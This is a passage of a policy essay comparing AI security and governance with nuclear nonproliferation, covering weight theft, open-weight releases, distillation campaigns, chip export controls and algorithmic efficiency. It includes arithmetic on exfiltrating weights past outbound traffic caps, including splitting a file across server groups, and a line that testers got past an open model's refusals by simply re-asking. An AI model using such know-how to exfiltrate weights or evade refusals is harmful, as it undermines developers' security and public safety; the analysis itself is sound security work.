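One leak can also give many people a copy of a model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of a language model called LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum for anyone to download. Someone who steals weights can sell copies to any number of buyers and publish the file afterward, whereas a stolen warhead can be sold to only one buyer, who then has a reason to guard it.

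Police cannot recover stolen model weights the way they can recover a stolen warhead. If they seize the thief's hard drive, they cannot know how many copies the thief made first.

### A terabyte in about two hours

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries a billion bits a second can move it in about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and would take about 6.2 hours. A thief could halve these times by compressing each weight to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality.

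Model weights are far larger than the text answers customers need, so defenders can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At a limit of 10 million bits a second, sending out a terabyte takes about nine days. A thief who used only 1 percent of that capacity, to hide in ordinary traffic, would need about two and a half years, and the model would be obsolete by then. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025.

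This defense gets harder as a company sells more. Google's programming interface handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October. If a tenth of those tokens were in answers, at about four bytes each, the answers would total a terabyte every 78 minutes. A company of that size needs a separate cap for each group of servers, and a thief who controlled many groups could take a piece of the file from each. A cap also doesn't stop an employee from copying the file onto a storage drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes.

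### Theft

The standard guide to these defenses is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. They also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop:

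1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies;
5. those agencies' top-priority operations.

The fifth level is meant to defend against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which builds on the RAND report.

The leading American companies are well short of that. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments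 without access to its internal systems.

The exact level is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders and state hackers using chains of unknown software flaws were outside the scope of its current safeguards. It also said that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. So a government that badly wanted a model's weights would have a reasonable chance of getting them.

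Better security would slow the companies down. Rosen wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Researchers who have to ask permission to see a model will run fewer experiments on it. As with other safety measures, a rule that applied to every company would keep the careful ones from falling behind. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more.

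Even perfect protection for model weights would not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a spy could learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A cap on outgoing data would not stop someone from sending out a two-page description of a technique.

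### Deliberate release

A developer can also publish the weights. Users can then run the model privately and pay only for computing, but the developer can't monitor them, ban them or repair a safeguard in copies already downloaded. If someone uses the model in an attack, no company has records of what they asked it to do.

The best open models are Chinese, and by most estimates they are about half a year behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on hacking. One was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert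 about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of the gap between models than of what either could do to a well-run company.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it concluded that open models were catching up. Other measurements make the trend less clear. The research organization Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to *Open-weight models*. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months, using different tests from AISI's.

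Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. All these estimates compare released models, so they exclude any that companies use only internally.

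A gap of several months can still mean a large difference in capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would soon match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April.

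The safeguards on open models hardly slowed AISI's testers. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again. A long run on the simulated network with V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at the developer's listed prices, compared with $85 for either Claude model, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

AGI differs most clearly from nuclear weapons in the open release of models. No government has ever released a working bomb for others to copy, but companies regularly do something close to this with models that were near the frontier six months earlier, so others need spies only to get the most recent models.

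### Distillation

A competitor can gain some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a rival does it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

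Some requests from DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces examples for teaching another model to reason. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that its scores could guide another model's training. A single request like this looks innocent, but Anthropic recognized the campaigns because thousands of similar requests arrived from coordinated accounts, all aimed at a few valuable skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

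A cap on outgoing data cannot prevent distillation, because the distiller collects the same answers that the company sells to its customers. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, all 16 million would total about 64 gigabytes, or 6 percent of the terabyte in the earlier example.

The reported campaigns then grew. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that accounts linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions a single Alibaba operation with 151 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on September 30, according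 to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The US government went further than the companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. If the allegation is correct, distillation can pass on part of a new model's ability within weeks, though in so short a time it probably affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

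The advisory says DeepSeek's distillation for two models took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models. Epoch AI dates their releases to August and September 2025. Either the dates are wrong or DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for later versions.

Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called them an attempt to hold back China's progress and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. He is right about the technique, but that does not answer the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts to get access to a product they were not allowed to buy. His argument about motives is stronger, because Anthropic supports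 export controls on chips, and its account lets it attribute Chinese progress to copying instead of to a failure of those controls.

There is good evidence that large-scale distillation took place, since two competing companies and the US government all describe it. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much it contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. A distiller still needs a good model of its own and the chips to train it, so the result is a partial imitation. Nobody outside these companies can say whether open models would be eight or eighteen months behind without distillation.

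The same advisory accuses Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Z.ai makes GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. So even if a company guards its weights perfectly, some of its model's abilities may still reach the public through a competitor.

### Nuclear designs leaked too

The design of the atomic bomb was also copied. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 closely followed the American design. The United States still had its own plans, and it did not identify Fuchs as a spy until after the Soviet test.

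The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan did something similar with enrichment technology. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took home designs for its centrifuges. Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for its bombs. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya plans for a warhead. Investigators also found electronic copies of warhead designs on network members' computers, so by then these designs could be copied as easily as any other file.

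But these copies alone did not give anyone a bomb. The Soviet Union needed four years to build one after Fuchs described the design, largely because it had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. When Libya gave up its program in 2003, it had the warhead plans and thousands of centrifuge parts but was still far from having enough enriched uranium for a weapon.

Plans also leave out much of what their makers know. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on interviews with American bomb designers. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and from working with one another, and can't fully write down. A designer needs it to judge, for instance, whether a small change to a tested bomb will matter. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that later programs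 generally took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though their scientists knew a bomb was possible and some worked from stolen plans. They even suggested that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons, the skill might die out with the last designers.

It is unclear how much a lack of skill slowed later nuclear weapons programs, because most had less money than the Manhattan Project and all had to produce fissile material. But a stolen design provided neither the skill nor the material.

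Stolen weights are much closer to a finished weapon than to the plans for one, because they remove much more of the work. AI developers have tacit knowledge too, about which data to use and how to rescue a failing training run, but a thief who has the finished weights doesn't need it, or need to understand why the model works. The thief does need chips and suitable software, which is widely available for common designs but which the thief might have to steal for unusual ones. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit in the memory of 16 Nvidia H200 chips, which a small company could afford.

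### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A developer with a million chips could run its model on 62,500 sets of 16 chips, while a thief with 16 chips could run it on only one. Much of AI's value comes from running many copies all day, so a stolen model would add little to a country's economy or research unless the thief also had many chips. Large chip orders are harder to hide from export controls than small ones.

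The thief also needs people who can improve the model. A stolen model can help them by explaining its own code, suggesting experiments and writing training data for a successor, whereas Fuchs's description gave Soviet engineers only the information written in it. The thief could also distill the model without fraudulent accounts or limits on use. The model's help makes up for some missing expertise, but a team that has never trained a frontier model would probably still waste time and compute on mistakes the original developers had learned to avoid.

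A stolen model loses its advantage as other models improve. Suppose a thief steals a model on the day of its release, open-weight models reach the same level L months later, and capability doubles every D months. After t months, the stolen model is 2^((L − t)/D) times as capable as the best model the thief could have downloaded for free. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four, it is about 2.8 times as capable at first, 1.7 times after three months, and no more capable after six. Compared with the frontier, the stolen model is half as capable after four months and an eighth as capable after a year.

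On these assumptions, theft is worth a lot for a few months and very little after a year. A thief gains more by taking a model before its release. If the theft happened three months earlier, the initial advantage would be 4.8 times. If AI began to speed up its own development, the stakes would rise steeply, and a single theft could wipe out the lead that a national strategy depended on. A country that already has strong developers gains less, because it starts closer to the frontier.

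The calculation concerns a model's value in competition, which Schelling called strength. A model's power to hurt doesn't depend on how it compares with newer models. If it can help someone make a dangerous virus today, it will still be able to do so in five years. Its age matters only if defenses have improved, for example because companies that make DNA to order have learned to recognize dangerous requests. The same is true of fraud against people who have never heard of the latest trick, and of a government's use of AI to read its citizens' messages.

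Hacking falls somewhere in between. An old model will find fewer flaws in software that newer models have already checked, but it can still attack organizations that are slow to install fixes, such as a hospital that updates its computers once a year. Epoch AI describes an experiment from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 read security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but users had not yet received. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

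According to AISI, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Project Glasswing used that time to repair software. A theft of model weights would shorten it without warning, and some damage can't be repaired even when defenders have time. The NSA warned on December 2 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten widely used encryption, and Faisal reports that, according to the agency, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. New encryption will protect messages sent after the switch, but not those already recorded.

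## Fissile material and computer chips as points of control

Stolen designs alone never gave a country a bomb, because it still had to make fissile material. Similarly, training a frontier model requires many advanced chips, however much the developer knows about the method. Several proposals that Hatz reviewed therefore treat the supply of chips as AI's counterpart to fissile material. The comparison works if chips are a chokepoint, an input that a project cannot do without and that a few actors can withhold.

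### What makes fissile material a chokepoint

A bomb maker has no practical substitute for highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which has nearly the same chemical and physical properties, so separating the two is difficult and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel usually releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect at a distance.

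Weapon-grade material also has few everyday uses. Some research reactors and naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, but most power reactors use low-enriched fuel. Exporters can therefore refuse to sell weapon-grade uranium without disrupting electricity supplies.

Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which would need further enrichment for use in a weapon, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. They differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

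The exact figures are disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 of uranium-235. If the lower figures are right, a state that diverted less than today's significant quantity might still have enough for a bomb. Inspectors can still weigh these smaller amounts.

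### Plants small enough to hide

Plants that make fissile material have become much easier to hide. During the Second World War, the gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres under one roof and employed about 12,000 people. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to R. Scott Kemp, an American nuclear scientist quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year. Kemp put the cost at as little as $20 million in 2014.

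*Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* gives similar figures for a plant with about 1,000 centrifuges: 500 square meters and 200 kilowatts. Satellites would have little chance of finding such a plant unless analysts already knew roughly where to look.

Iran built two enrichment plants in secret. An exiled opposition group revealed the one at Natanz in 2002, while it was still under construction. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about the other, which it was building inside a mountain at Fordow, and American, British and French leaders announced it publicly a few days later. So informants and intelligence agencies did more to expose the plants than physical traces did.

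Once Fordow was discovered, its size was itself suspicious. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and Iran's basic model did roughly one separative work unit a year. The plant would have needed 40 years to make one year's fuel for a large power reactor, but less than two years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

In the months after the June 2025 strikes on Iran's enrichment plants, inspectors could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of the country's uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is more than ten significant quantities. Control of fissile material has never been complete, and its record is a fairer standard for chip controls than perfection.

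### Few suppliers and very large sites

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for treating chips as a chokepoint. It compares the inputs to AI and finds that compute is the easiest to control, because outsiders can detect it, owners can withhold it, it can be counted, and few companies make it. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy.

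Advanced AI chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment, which in this respect makes them a better point of control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars. By contrast, the goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses that are controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

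Frontier training is also still done at sites that are hard to miss, as uranium enrichment once was at Oak Ridge. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest sites take around two years to build and are approaching a gigawatt of power, which is enough for about a million American homes and about 5,000 times the power of the small centrifuge plant.

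Establishing what goes on inside a data center is harder. IAEA inspectors can detect particles of enriched uranium on a cloth wiped across a surface, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model carries no such trace. Chips also pass through ports without setting off radiation detectors. Because the same chips run chatbots, search engines and drug research, their presence in a building does not show that anything is wrong.

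Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. They are right about the material, but Sastry and colleagues suggest a closer match, in which a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. Chips and centrifuges are both reusable machines. Governments have tried to control centrifuges for decades, with mixed results, but when they lost control of one, they could still look for the uranium it enriched. A data center instead produces a file of model weights, and anyone who gets a copy can use the model without training it.

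### Smuggling

American export rules bar Chinese buyers from many of the best AI chips, and prosecutors have described several large schemes to get around them. In March 2026 the United States charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer with sending at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal agents have also arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers.

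Export controls on chips that pass through several countries depend on the laws in each of them. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. The group allegedly forged documents, faked a data center audit and got 74 servers out before officials seized the other 56 at the border. Mills (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*, adds that breaking American chip controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to rely on other charges, such as breach of trust.

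In four American chip-smuggling cases since 2025, prosecutors allege the same ordinary methods, shell companies and false paperwork (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Nobody knows how many shipments went undetected.

But smuggling does less damage to chip control than it would to nuclear control. If 1 percent of the world's plutonium went missing, that would be enough for hundreds of bombs, whereas 1 percent of the world's AI chips provides 1 percent of its AI compute. If the servers in the $2.5 billion case cost $300,000 each and held eight chips, they would contain about 67,000 chips, enough to train a serious model. If each chip matched an H100, however, together they would have less than 5 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

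### Imitation

Horowitz and Kahn also expect the concentration of suppliers to be temporary, because export controls give the excluded country a reason to make its own chips. China is trying to do this. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. If each is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, meeting that target would add 480,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of the capacity of Colossus 2.

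Chinese factories make these chips with older lithography machines, which need more steps and produce more defective chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine. It could generate the light but had not produced a working chip, and people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Chip supply therefore looks like a chokepoint for the next few years, but probably not for decades. Fissile material has been fairly similar, since the Soviet Union produced its own within four years of the first American bomb.

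### A requirement that keeps shrinking

The deepest difference is that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls over time. Developers find better algorithms and better training data, so the same chips produce a more capable model. Researchers describe this with a simple formula:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a capability needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. A developer who needs C chips today will need C/g^t chips after t years, for a training run of the same length. If efficiency triples every year, the developer will need 1/27 as many chips after three years.

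If a model needs 100,000 chips for a hundred days, each chip might draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the site would need 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Three years later, the same model would need about 3,700 chips drawing 5 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centers. After six years, it would need 137 chips drawing about 190 kilowatts, slightly less than the small centrifuge plant.

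Better chips make training cheaper still. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If efficiency also tripled every year, the cost of training a model to a fixed capability would fall about 89-fold in three years, from $1 billion to $11 million.

The amount of fissile material a bomb needs does not shrink like this. Designers have learned to use less, but even if the IAEA's figures are eight times too high, correcting them would be a one-time change to a standard that has lasted for decades. If efficiency triples each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of eight in less than two years. Centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller but did not change the amount of uranium a bomb needs.

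### How fast it shrinks

Estimates of the rate vary widely. In a standard estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Pretraining is the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead examines the cost of running models, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. Excluding those two factors, the gain from algorithms was about threefold a year.

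Both studies may miss much of the recent progress, because developers now put a lot of effort into post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes these stages and offers a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from an organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI, looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. For each level, it fits a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median of these lines gives a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights gives 60.

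At the other extreme, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether steady invention explains the gains at all. They trained small language models, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. A much larger gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one.

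This matters for chip control because a growing advantage over an old design can look like continuing progress. Suppose nobody invents anything after the transformer, but developers keep buying more chips. The measured gain over the LSTM will rise every year, yet a model that already uses a transformer will need as many chips as before. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. The remaining factor of 2.6 does not depend on scale. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this remainder amounts to about 9 percent a year from 2012 to 2023.

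The table applies these rates to a country that has only a tenth of the chips used for today's best model and can't get more. The country would have to wait ln(10)/ln(g) years for efficiency gains to make up the difference.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly factor | Reduction after three years | Wait with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as converted by Tadepalli | Gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09 | 1.3-fold | 26.5 years |
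| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 20-fold | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 1,000-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | All training, median | 16 | 4,100-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI | All training, weighted average | 60 | 216,000-fold | 7 months |

The lowest figure is almost certainly too low for this purpose. Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models and extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also left out most improvements in data and post-training, which Epoch AI suspects are a large part of the total. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year from this comparison.

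The highest figures are probably too high. They depend on a few models at each level, and developers may have tuned some of them to do well on tests. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader called the result an overestimate but also thought threefold was too low. A rate between twofold and tenfold a year seems most plausible, which would make the wait between one and just over three years.

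Part of the gain also depends on whether the leaders let others distill their stronger models, which saves a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. A country that could no longer distill its rivals' models would have to wait longer.

A shortage of chips might slow the search for better algorithms too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. A country with few chips might therefore make fewer such advances itself, though it could still use those that others publish or fail to keep secret.

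### What a shortage of chips can do

Supporters and critics of chip control disagree less than they seem to. Sastry and colleagues suggest that it may influence when people get a capability and who gets it first, but not whether they ever get it. Horowitz and Kahn likewise think export controls give a country a window of time before its competitors catch up. On both accounts, controlling chips can delay a capability but can't deny it for good.

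Chip control is better at limiting scale. Efficiency gains help everyone who learns of them, so a country with a tenth of its rival's chips still has a tenth of its rival's effective compute after both adopt a better algorithm. It can run about a tenth as many copies of an equally good model. The gap widens if the rival keeps buying chips. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

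Suppose a restricted country starts with a tenth of the leader's training compute and gets no more chips. The leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, and efficiency triples each year for both. After three years, the restricted country can train a model with 2.7 times the effective compute of the leader's original one, but by then the leader has 1,250 times as much effective compute as the restricted country.

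A 1,250-fold disadvantage could be decisive in a contest for economic or military strength, but it doesn't protect against a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus. The delay helps against that danger only if governments and companies use it to prepare defenses.

Some dangerous models need so few chips that a limit on chips would not affect them. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialized systems can have harmful abilities with far less compute than frontier models use, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated.

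## Nuclear tests and the evidence of AI capability

A government could count every chip in a rival's data centers and still not know what the rival's models can do. With nuclear weapons, a test explosion provided evidence of capability. The builders learned that their device worked, and rivals could detect the explosion. If the news got out, the new capability also became common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew about it and knew that everyone else did too. Deterrence depends heavily on common knowledge, because a threat works only if the target believes the weapon is real and the owner can count on that belief.

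### From Trinity to the test-ban network

The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. The builders needed it because they were unsure of the design. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that often splits spontaneously, so a bomb that fired one piece into another would have started its chain reaction too early and blown itself apart with little effect. Scientists at Los Alamos instead surrounded a plutonium sphere with explosives that had to go off almost simultaneously to squeeze it evenly. They bet on the result, with guesses ranging from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was a little over 20,000 tons.

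Almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project learned of the bomb from the Trinity test. The Army's cover story was that an ammunition store had blown up. Eight days later Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, who showed little interest but already knew about the project from his spies. Most of the world learned of the bomb on August 6, when Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima.

Some of the project's scientists wanted to show the bomb's power without killing anyone. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago chaired by the physicist James Franck proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The bomb might also have failed during a demonstration, and the United States had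 only two ready in early August.

Japan's response to Hiroshima suggests that a demonstration would have left a lot of room for doubt. The government sent the physicist Yoshio Nishina to the ruins to find out whether the weapon really was atomic, and he confirmed that it was. But the bombing did not show how many more bombs the Americans had, and Admiral Soemu Toyoda argued that they could not have many.

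The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, without announcing it. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter, and other American and British flights gathered more. Chemists could date the explosion because it had created many radioactive isotopes at once, and these decay at different rates. The amount of barium-140 halves about every 13 days and that of zirconium-95 about every 64, so the ratio of barium-140 to zirconium-95 halves about every 16 days. A sample with 80 percent of the starting ratio is about five days old. Reactor waste builds up over months, so different pairs of isotopes in it would have given different dates.

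Even this evidence did not convince everyone. The CIA had estimated that summer that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. Iskander Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute describes high-level doubters who "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American monopoly was over until they saw other supporting intelligence. President Truman made the Soviet bomb common knowledge when he announced the test on September 23. By January 1953 the Soviets had tested three bombs, yet Truman, who had just left office, told a reporter he was not convinced that they had a working one.

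Detection has since become much more reliable. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but most of its monitoring network is running. The treaty provides for 321 stations that detect ground vibrations, sound in the oceans and air, or airborne radioactive material. In 2006 the unfinished network recorded North Korea's first test, even though it was small. Two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon that matched the test. Together, the two kinds of evidence help rule out earthquakes, which don't release radioactive xenon, and medical isotope plants, which release it without shaking the ground.

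### Bombs that nobody tested

Countries have built nuclear weapons without testing them. The bomb used on Hiroshima had an untested design. It contained uranium, which allowed the simpler method of firing one piece into another, and its designers were confident that it would work. They also had too little enriched uranium to spare any for a test. South Africa built six bombs that worked the same way and never exploded one. Israel has never declared a nuclear weapon or openly tested one. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, near the South Atlantic, and experts still disagree about whether it was a secret Israeli test.

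The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. It relies on laboratory experiments and computer simulations, which it can check against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Builders can manage without a new test if the design is simple or they have enough data from earlier tests.

The signal that a test sends to other governments is harder to replace. South Africa planned, in a severe crisis, to tell Western governments privately about its bombs and, if that did not bring help, to reveal them publicly or explode one. Israel has not needed to do this because other governments already believe it has the bomb, partly from photographs taken inside its nuclear complex that Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave to a London newspaper in 1986.

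Leaks and reputation can replace a nuclear test, but only because everyone already knows what a nuclear bomb does. Hiroshima showed this, so later nuclear states did not have to demonstrate it again. If a government announced that it had superintelligence, other governments would have no such example from which to judge what this meant.

### What developers learn from evaluations

AI developers find out what a model can do mainly through evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks. A good score is firm evidence of an ability if the task was realistic and the model had not seen the answers. A poor score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because better instructions or more computing time might have raised the score.

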